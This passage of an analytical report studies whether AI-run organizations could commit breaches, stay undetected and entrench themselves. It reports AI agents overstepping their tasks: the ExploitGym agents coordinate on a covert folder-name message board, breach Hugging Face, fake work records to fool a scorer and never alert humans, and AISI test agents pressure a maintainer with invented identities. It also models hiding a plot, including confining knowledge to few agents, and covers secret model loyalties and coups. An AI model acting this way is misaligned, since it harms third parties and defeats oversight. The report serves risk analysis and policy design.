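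The Gemini and Medicare cases give only an upper limit on detection time. Google confirmed the May intrusions about four months later, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, but it may have known about them within days. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach 98 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, which suggests the company had known for some time.

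Under the delay formula, a four-month delay reduces the deterrent value of losing an organization's future profits by less than 2 per cent. Silence does more damage by keeping other possible victims from checking their own systems. Anthropic, for example, would have had no particular reason to do its July review without OpenAI's announcement.

In the Canadian case, detection did not lead to a culprit. Transluce reported attempts on the archive's website about four months after the first one, and described them as rudimentary and apparently failed. It said the activity was consistent with what it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently link the two. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Levine's condition rules out this situation, where observers know that somebody has misbehaved but not who, and response time can't start until they find out.

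Acting in public view does not guarantee quick detection either. Fortune (2026), drawing on the work of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, reported that OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, all publicly readable.

AISI was much quicker. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its machines. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to 4 August. AISI thinks it could have been quicker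 still, because its general monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact and nothing watched the test as it ran.

In the worst of these attempts, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a human maintainer, who refused to approve it. An attacker cannot hurry human approval, however fast it writes messages, but this safeguard works only while the human can't be fooled. AISI warns that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on somebody being alert. AISI's test conditions made misconduct more likely than in ordinary use, so ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents normally behave this way.

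The Cathedral test comes closest to a race between equals. Cathedral develops offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US government, and Anthropic rewards outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Cathedral's human researchers tried to break in for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The agents did not reach Anthropic's source code or the files that make up its models.

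On this evidence, AI sped up the attack a lot, but a well-equipped defender was still fast enough to protect what mattered most to it. The evidence is thin. Each company has a commercial interest in its version of events, and they disagree about whether Cathedral followed the programme's rules, since Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done. Anthropic's statement also omits how long the agents were inside before its monitoring noticed them. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered the test on 28 October, so outside experts have had little time to examine it.

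### How long human intruders and fraudsters go unnoticed

Security firms and accountants have measured for years how long human wrongdoers go undetected. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates computer intrusions and publishes their dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's entry until the victim discovers it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and in those where North Korean IT workers had got jobs under false pretences.

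The difference reflects what the intruders wanted. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) finds that victims first heard of the breach from the attacker in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Across all cases, victims found the evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time, outsiders told them 34 per cent of the time, and attackers told them 14 per cent of the time. An organization trying to entrench itself would want to stay hidden until it had finished, so spies are a better guide to its behaviour than extortionists.

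The payments firm's 60-day breach succeeds if nobody notices for 50 days. If the regulator were as quick as Mandiant's typical victim, with a median detection time of 14 days and the same chance of discovery every day, the breach would have an 8 per cent chance of success. If the regulator were as slow as the victims of espionage, the chance would be 75 per cent. The firm needs a 33 per cent chance for the breach to be worthwhile, so the faster regulator would deter it but the slower one would not.

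Defenders detect intrusions much faster than they used to. The median time was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, a website that republishes security news. It had fallen to 10 days by 2023 and has risen slightly since. Some attackers have also become much faster. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often pass their access to another group, and the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the groups now arrange the handover in advance, which shows that planning can remove a delay that working faster could not. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploit a new software flaw, on average, seven days before its maker releases a fix.

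Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributes the great majority to ordinary human and organizational failures. Its figures are a useful baseline from just before AI agents began breaking into companies by themselves.

Fraud by insiders lasts much longer. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it, down from 18 months in 2016 but unchanged since 2022. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. An AI-run firm would have few employees but would still have customers and suppliers.

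A year's delay does not make most fraud worthwhile for a firm with a good business to lose. With d at 0.95 a year, even a fraud that lasts five years has to bring in about 3.4 times the firm's honest profit to pay. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, a third of the frauds in the ACFE's collection ended within six months and 5 per cent ran for more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for the first group and $1.12 million for the second.

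Duration probably does not explain all of that gap. Owners and executives can steal more than clerks and can also hide it for longer. The ACFE's median loss is $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives and $50,000 for those by employees. An AI-run firm that cheats as a matter of policy is more like a dishonest owner than a dishonest clerk. Detection also does not always bring punishment. Only 54 per cent of the cases went to law enforcement, and some of the victims who did not report theirs said they feared bad publicity.

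The AI cases don't show whether people catch AI agents more slowly or more quickly than human intruders. Detection took Anthropic about three months and AISI three days, against Mandiant's median of 14 days. But dwell time measures how long an intruder had been inside when the victim found out, and the test runs in Anthropic's earliest incident had ended long before anybody read the records. Only Anthropic and AISI have given both a start and a detection date, and two cases cannot show a trend.

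### What undetected cases hide

Detection times can be measured only for breaches that somebody detects. The ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not include every fraud and that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. The median duration of the frauds it does count is 12 months. Suppose that nobody ever finds 40 of every 100 frauds. If those 40 outlast the 60 that examiners find, the median for all 100 is the time by which 83 per cent of the detected frauds had been caught, which the ACFE's figures put somewhere between one and five years.

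For the same reason, a longer median dwell time can be a result of better detection. If investigators get better at finding spies who have been in a network for a year, those cases enter the statistics and raise the median. Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 days to 14 largely to the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases it handled. There may have been more such intruders, or victims may have found more of the ones already there.

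Some victims will never know how long the intruder was there. Many companies keep system logs for 90 days, while Mandiant describes one hidden access tool that stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Some intruders also delete or alter logs. An AI-run organization that breaks the law would have a further advantage, because it writes most of the records an auditor would want to see.

Even a small chance of permanent secrecy weakens deterrence a great deal. Suppose that punishment normally follows after one period, but that with probability u nobody ever notices and the organization goes on cheating for good. Good conduct then pays only if

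g ≤ h × (1/(1 − d + du) − 1).

With d = 0.95, a 10% chance that nobody ever notices the breach lowers the limit from 19 times honest profit to 5.9 times, and a 50% chance lowers it to 0.9 times. Published detection times leave out this chance, so they can make enforcement look much stronger than it is.

Entrenchment itself is less likely to stay hidden, because an entrenched organization would sooner or later do something like ignore a fine, and people would notice. It is therefore reasonably safe to believe that no AI-run organization has entrenched itself so far. It is much less certain that none has begun to try, since the early stages of an attempt would look like the test breaches of 2026, and most victims of those breaches seem to have learned about them from someone else.

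## Can AI staff carry out a large breach together without being exposed?

More than half of the tips that expose workplace fraud come from employees, so a human-run firm that planned to disable its regulator would have to worry about its own staff. Any of them might report the plan, refuse to do their part, or give it away by mistake. Suppose n people take part and each keeps the secret with probability s, whatever the others do. The chance that the secret holds is then

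s^n.

If each person is 99 per cent likely to keep a secret, ten people will all keep it about 90 per cent of the time, a hundred people 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand people about once in 23,000 attempts. The payments firm needs at least a one in three chance of success to make its breach worthwhile, so it could involve at most 109 people, even if nothing else could go wrong.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, added time to this kind of calculation. Each of N conspirators has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a given year. The chance that it has come out after t years is

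1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where e is about 2.718. If p is one in a thousand, a hundred people have a 38 per cent chance of exposure within five years, and a thousand people have a 96 per cent chance. (These numbers are invented. Grimes estimated his from known scandals and then used the model to judge popular conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landings.) The leak need not be deliberate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same model, counts the accidental release of documents as well as whistle-blowing.

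Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the incorrect formula he had first published for groups whose size changes, but left his conclusions as they were. In the corrected version, the chance of exposure never falls over time, so people who leave a plot slow the growth of the risk but do not undo it.

Because the data come from scandals that somebody exposed, the model may overstate how often people talk. For very large groups, however, it understates the risk of exposure. The formula caps the rate of exposure at one a year, so even a million conspirators would have an absurdly high 37 per cent chance of keeping quiet for the first year.

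If the model is right, a fast breach is also much easier to keep secret. Over the 60 days that the payments firm needs, the hundred people above would have less than a 2 per cent chance of exposure. That figure is probably too low, because someone asked to help disable a regulator today has more reason to talk than someone keeping quiet about an old lie.

Outsiders may notice a large operation even if every insider is loyal. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) pointed out that an intruder who is already inside has to hide every trace, while the defender needs to find only one. Discovery becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads to more systems.

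Bejtlich, who taught computer security, added that this depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which they often don't control. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) he rejected the idea that some intruders are too crafty to catch, but accepted that those who stay briefly or steal little are harder to spot. The payments firm's plan can't be small, because the firm has to deal with the regulator, the shops, the courts and the other processors.

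### Staff who are copies of one model

The formula s^n relies on each person deciding independently. This is roughly true of people in a plot, who have different consciences, friends and fears. But an AI-run firm could staff a whole operation with copies of one model, which have had the same training and will tend to respond alike to the same situation.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that copies of the payments firm's model would never report a breach, and a 20 per cent chance that each copy would report it 5 per cent of the time. On average, a copy then keeps quiet 99 per cent of the time, just like the people above. But a hundred copies, or a thousand, would all keep the secret 80 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a hundred people. Nearly all the risk of exposure depends on which kind of model the firm has, so adding more staff hardly changes it. For the same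 reason, a human leader who wanted to seize power might prefer loyal AI staff to soldiers and officials.

Shared loyalty doesn't prevent accidents. Copies work on different tasks with different information, so their mistakes are probably less alike than their motives. If each of a thousand copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaving a trace that gives the plan away, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. The risk that someone reports the plan lowers this to 29 per cent, which is too low for the payments firm.

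AI copies can also exchange information much faster than people can, which should make it easier to divide the work and correct mistakes. But they communicate through computer systems that usually keep a record, whereas human conspirators can talk in a park. The organization could delete those records, but their absence might also attract an auditor's attention.

Investigators would have an advantage in questioning AI staff, provided they could get access to the model. A human witness remembers earlier interviews, but a copy restarted from the same saved state does not, so an investigator can try 300 lines of questioning on what is effectively the same witness. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a confession, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Here, too, the results may not be independent. Interviewing a model that never confesses 300 times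 achieves no more than interviewing it once, while a question that makes one copy talk will probably work on the others.

### Misconduct without a plot

All of this assumes that the staff know they are taking part in a breach, but they don't always need to. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running the same model. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the rules of conduct set by the model's developer. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, whose Claude models were the main subject.

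The researchers used 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents ran a consultancy, with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on major enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market share and higher profits. Countrywide Financial pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending and settled for hundreds of millions of dollars.

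In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders who approved one another's work. One program was to recommend news articles in a market where false stories attracted more readers. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

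The single agent did the whole job. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told it to simulate a discussion among the consultancy's staff and allowed it more rounds of work on the software. An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a scale based on the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers could assess the software without a judge by running it and counting the false stories or missed cases of sepsis.

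The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

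Some of the consultancy gap arose because single agents refused to write a proposal more often than teams did, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. When Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the judge's original seven-point scale, so more than three-quarters of it remained. They also had people rate the ethics of 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing their origin. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72.

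Their explanation is that dividing the work also divided the responsibility. A manager split the job into parts, each agent attended to its own part, and any constraint the manager had not written into the instructions tended to disappear. Agents doing financial projections or web searches raised no ethical concerns. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would maximize false stories and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without comment.

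The misconduct that Shen and colleagues describe came from the way the agents divided their work, so catching a conspirator would not have prevented it. The agents did not agree to break any rule, and the one with the method for promoting false stories submitted it openly for approval.

An organization that wanted to commit a breach could make exposure less likely by limiting how many agents understand the plan, because the n in s^n counts only those who understand enough to expose it. If the payments firm needs a thousand agents but only 20 can see what the work is for, and each of those has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the secret holds 82 per cent of the time. Human organizations also withhold information for this reason, but the study suggests that a team of agents can end up divided this way without anyone intending it. However, an agent that does not know the aim cannot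 adapt when the regulator does something unexpected, and an outsider who reads all the emails can still see the whole plan.

The effect depends heavily on the model. The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but not in the news task. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models showed no gap in most scenarios, but GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow instructions for working in a team, such as how to format emails. The researchers tried 90 arrangements of three to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the team's structure. Adding reviewers was not enough to close it either. The study therefore shows that agents running a well-behaved model can form a badly behaved organization, but it does not show how often this happens with newer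 models. The consultancy's proposals were also never carried out.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents knowingly took part in misconduct together. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not plan to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on public sale.

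There are two detailed accounts, published on the same day. One is OpenAI's own technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and let the company remove confidential details. They say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

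The agents got their software from a shared internal store. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages there by writing them in the names of new folders. Others found the messages and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They used login details they had found on the public internet and flaws in the platform's systems to take control of some of its servers and copy private data. OpenAI says they went from running commands on one machine to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

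Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined it. But these 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had started, and they were not typical. The board attracted the agents with the strongest reason to cheat, since 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of the test's 898, that no model has ever solved.

Some agents acted as managers. One with an unusually large budget sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they developed a way to sign messages. To get results that would help the others, several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test.

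Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked in order to fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to calculate the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

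OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. An AI classifier found evidence for both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they sought lasting control of anything.

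Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one that refused to take part and another that avoided the most destructive options but carried on. An agent also vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised account, and the agent that had suggested it complied. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators searched showed an agent considering it. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

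The attack ended mostly by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down before they had finished. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. After an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity on its internal systems, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July.

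OpenAI had noticed something wrong much earlier. Agents had built a similar board in the same store during training in May, and by about 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board and a route through the network. They decided to let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

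In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, which fits Bejtlich's argument that a bigger intrusion is more likely to attract attention. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed the flaw, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realize how important the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

OpenAI had detected its agents' misuse of the store by 27 June at the latest, but did not stop the tests for good until 23 days later. The agents did not need secrecy during that time, because the people who knew about their conduct did not think it was serious enough to stop.

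### Could agents like these entrench an organization?

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives a personal view that goes beyond the joint report. She thinks the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating by single agents that researchers knew about six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

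OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and misleading messages from other agents, all at the same time. In its early experiments, agents given the instructions OpenAI uses in its products were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This is some evidence about how agents behave for OpenAI's customers, but little about how they would behave for an organization that writes its own instructions and wants to commit a breach.

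Cotra's strongest evidence is how easily the agents cooperated. Hundreds of them joined a serious breach within hours, and none reported it. But if each agent decided independently and had a 99.6 per cent chance of staying silent, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that none of 700 agents reported the breach, while among 5,000 agents at least one would almost certainly report it. The conclusion that larger groups would also stay silent therefore depends on assuming that the copies share a disposition not to report. The records make that plausible, but they do not show what agents would do if they could easily reach a person. A regulator could require every AI-run firm to give its agents an easy way to do so.

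The attack also showed that a campaign can outlast the agents that begin it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. An organization could therefore carry on a long breach even if each member of its AI staff lasted only a few days.

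The attack provides much less evidence about secrecy. The agents put a lot of effort into faking records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records contained some small-scale faking. But they were trying to fool the automated scorer and gave very little thought to hiding from people. Cotra argues that they could easily have hidden from people if they had focused on it.

That may be true, but secrecy would have made recruiting harder. Most of the 700 joined because they came across a busy board that any agent with access to the store could read. Secret plotters would have to find recruits one by one and decide which of them to trust, and an organization that controlled its own staff would be better placed to do this than strangers in a test. These agents all came from one developer, so the attack is weaker evidence about cooperation between separate organizations.

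The agents also cooperated less well than one might expect from their number. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Their worst mistake was trying to fool a scorer that apparently did not exist. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no scorer that read the records, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had calculated in the first few hours. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days acting on the same mistaken belief. If the payments firm's copies shared a mistaken belief about the regulator, a thousand of them would be no more likely than one to discover the mistake.

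Investigators could study the attack because the agents had left a huge amount of evidence. They had 1.2 million entries from the board and could match well over 95 per cent of the messages they sampled to the agent that had written them. There was far too much evidence for people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, especially since reading the records might have encouraged it to side with the agents it was studying. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. An auditor of an AI-run firm would need access to its records and models, and an analyst that does not share the models' loyalties.

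Evidence is also not enough if nobody acts on it. In the earlier example, the payments firm used a thousand copies and had a 29 per cent chance of escaping both reports and mistakes, which was too low to make the breach worthwhile. That assumed every mistake led to a response. If the regulator ignored half the traces left by mistakes, as OpenAI's staff let the June alarm pass, the firm's chance would rise to 49 per cent and the breach would be worth attempting.

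## What would put an organization beyond punishment, and how long would it take?

Keeping its secret only gives the payments firm time to reach a position from which nobody can punish it. The 60 days assumed for this so far are an invented figure, and real routes could take anywhere from hours to decades.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technology and other strengths are enough to dominate the whole world (definition quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the actor's surroundings, so a technology that would have conquered everyone in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may have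 to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

Entrenchment takes much less than this, because there may be few others able to punish an organization. A firm that controlled the government of the only country where it did business would have little to fear from that country's courts, although other countries could still seize whatever it owned abroad. Others might also leave an organization alone if it could credibly threaten enormous damage, much as states hesitate to attack a nuclear power.

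Entrenchment time runs from the start of the breach, so lawful preparation does not count towards it. If an organization spends five years legally selling robots to an army and one afternoon turning them against the government, its entrenchment time is one afternoon. A step that nobody can speed up therefore lengthens entrenchment time only if it comes after the breach begins.

### Seizing a state by force

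Armed groups have often escaped punishment by taking over the state that runs the courts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, says there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

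Forethought argues that AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse or leak information. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a developer could train them to obey one person. Strikes would then achieve little, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped.

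All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In 2025 Forethought described such capabilities as much more advanced than anything then available. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single company could run one to ten billion copies of an AI, each working about five times as many hours as a person, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain.

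Forethought worries that a few people could get control of such systems in three ways. The head of an institution could have its AI staff trained to put the head's orders first. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which they would hide during testing and build into the models that replace them. Or a handful of executives and officials could keep the most capable models to themselves.

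These can combine. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, the US government gathers all advanced AI development into one project in 2030. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty into every later model. No outside organization is advanced enough to find it. Soon the army's drones and tanks are loyal to him too, and when the president escalates a conflict abroad, robots surround the White House. The story isn't evidence that such a plan would work, but it shows that the seizure itself can be the shortest part of the plan.

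The plotters in these accounts are people, but an AI-run organization could follow the same routes for itself. Forethought points out that a leader who staged a coup with AI systems that secretly had other goals might soon lose power to them.

An AI-run armed force, or whoever commands it, could get beyond punishment fastest. If its weapons obey even illegal orders, the breach begins with the order and could be over in hours or days. Equipping the force would take years, but this would be lawful and legislators could watch it happen. They could require beforehand that no single person commands enough autonomous weapons for a coup, or that large operations need several people's approval, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement, which could cut the response time to minutes.

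An outsider could get a similar result by hacking weapons that an army already uses. The attack might take only days, although finding enough flaws beforehand would take longer. The Hugging Face attack spread within hours, but an army should be a much harder target. Forethought thinks many weapons could share flaws, because a single AI project might design most of them. Suppose the outsider needs weapons from three suppliers and has an even chance of breaking into each. The chance of getting into all three is 12.5 per cent if the suppliers work independently, but 50 per cent if they all use the same software.

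Secret loyalties take much longer to produce a gain, because the slow steps come after the breach has begun. A developer has to build the loyalty in, later models have to inherit it, and an army has to test, buy and deploy the weapons. If that takes three years and an auditor has a 30 per cent chance each year of finding the loyalty, there is a 34 per cent chance that it stays hidden throughout. A second, independent auditor of the same quality would cut that chance to 12 per cent.

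But auditors who use the same methods would probably miss the same things, and a developer far ahead of everyone else might be the only one able to check its own models. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and code as well as the finished model, because traces of how somebody inserted a loyalty may be easier to find than the loyalty itself.

An organization could also build its own weapons in secret, even if no army had bought autonomous ones. Today somebody would notice, because the work takes many people a long time. Forethought expects that a single AI project could one day put more mental effort into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But if a weapon takes five years to design and one year to manufacture and test, AI that did the design a hundred times as fast would finish it in 18 days, and the weapon would still take more than a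 year. In that time, suppliers, electricity companies and tax inspectors could all notice something odd.

A company that already owned automated factories could avoid most of that delay. In another of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a company builds a huge industry of factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive switches them to making tiny armed drones only when the government tries to break the company up. That breach might take weeks or months. Forethought's report therefore recommends that governments supervise any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever it makes now.

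Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, so plotters must convince everyone else that resistance is pointless, whatever weapons they have. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the army relies on, so that it tells all their colleagues at once that the coup has broad support. An army that took advice from several unconnected systems would be harder to fool.

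### Taking power through politics

An organization could also take over a government without fighting, either as one of its agencies or as a firm with allies in office. It would first need to control the executive, and then have enough control over the legislature, the courts and the election authorities to stop any of them from reversing its gains. Political scientists call it backsliding when a leader gradually removes the checks on their power by working within the political system.

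AI would help with this in ordinary ways. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. Human officials can stall, refuse or go to the press, and a leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove that constraint. Forethought is especially concerned about institutions that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

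An organization that thinks faster can run a better campaign, but it can't make the election come sooner. If a country votes every four years, an organization that starts at a random moment waits two years on average. If its lead over its rivals lasts six months, there is a seven in eight chance that the lead will end before the vote. Judges and senior officials may serve longer than politicians.

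In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state has sole access to the best AI. He wins landslide elections, then secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify taking emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. Because an emergency can happen between elections, it might shorten the final stage to weeks or months, but he first spends years in politics preparing for that stage.

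Voters, journalists and opposition parties would see much of this happening but might still be unable to stop it. Each step could be legal or at least arguable, and by the time the leader did something plainly illegal, he might have appointed the judges. Auditors and alarms are little use here because the weak point is response time, as it was when OpenAI's staff saw their agents' message board and let the tests go on.

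A firm may also escape punishment because punishing it would do too much harm. Forethought points out that governments that live off natural resources often become less accountable to their citizens, and that tax revenue from AI projects could have the same effect. Such a government would presumably also hesitate to close its largest taxpayer. If every shop in the country took payments through the payments firm, withdrawing its licence would halt trade immediately, so the regulator would probably settle for a fine. The firm could reach that position through honest growth, without any breach. But a rule requiring every shop to keep a second processor would remove this protection.

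### Disabling rival AI projects

Rival developers are among those best able to find a secret loyalty, repair hacked systems or sell a government a replacement. A leading organization might therefore attack them before trying anything else. To disable them, it would have to delete or corrupt every copy of their models, including backups, or cut off their chips or electricity.

Getting into a rival's computers may take only hours, as in Cathedral's test of Anthropic, but a rival would guard its model files most carefully. Victims would notice a deletion at once. Small errors in their training code would be harder to spot, because the victims might blame their own mistakes, but the damage would build up more slowly.

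An attack on rivals gives the attacker more time but doesn't put it beyond punishment. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sets every rival back by four months. The rivals then need ten months to reach its present level. If each new model takes three months to train, the leader can finish three more generations in that time. Faster AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the number of chips limits the speed of a training run. The courts can still punish the leader throughout, and its rivals now have a good reason to look for evidence. The leader has to find another way to put itself beyond punishment within the ten months. Hacking weapons that are already in service might be quick enough, but winning an election probably would not be.

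Lawful methods could gain far more time. Forethought lists buying up chips and lobbying for restrictions on competitors, alongside sabotage, as ways for a front-runner to extend a temporary lead. It adds that a government could give one project a lead of many years by merging all advanced AI development into it. Forethought would accept such a merger only where other risks made it necessary. At least competitors and legislators would know about a merger and could argue against it.

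### Outgrowing everyone else

An organization that never attacked anyone might still become too rich to challenge. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organization RAND, built a model to find out when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows into lasting dominance, which he calls a decisive economic advantage. In that case, the leader's gains produce further gains, the gap keeps widening, and nothing the follower can afford to do will close it in time to matter.

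The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap how much more widely it uses AI. The hardware gap covers chips, data centres and power, and the capital gap covers other equipment and buildings. All gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The income gap is then

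0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap).

Several feedback loops can widen these gaps. Better AI may help build better AI. Developers may learn from wide use how to improve their AI, and improved AI attracts more use. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use. Copying, investment by the follower, and saturated markets work against these loops. If copying closed 14 per cent of the technology gap each year and nothing else affected it, the gap would halve in about five years.

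Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap. When hardware is plentiful, and the leader's initial head start is over,

yearly change in x = −a·x + b·z

yearly change in z = c·x − f·z.

Here a and f measure how fast the gaps close by themselves, b measures how much AI improves through use, and c measures how much use increases as AI improves. If a is positive, the lead dies out when a × f is larger than b × c (Sytsma's convergence regime) and grows when it is smaller (Sytsma's divergence regime). If AI helps so much in building better AI that the technology gap widens by itself, a is negative and the lead always grows.

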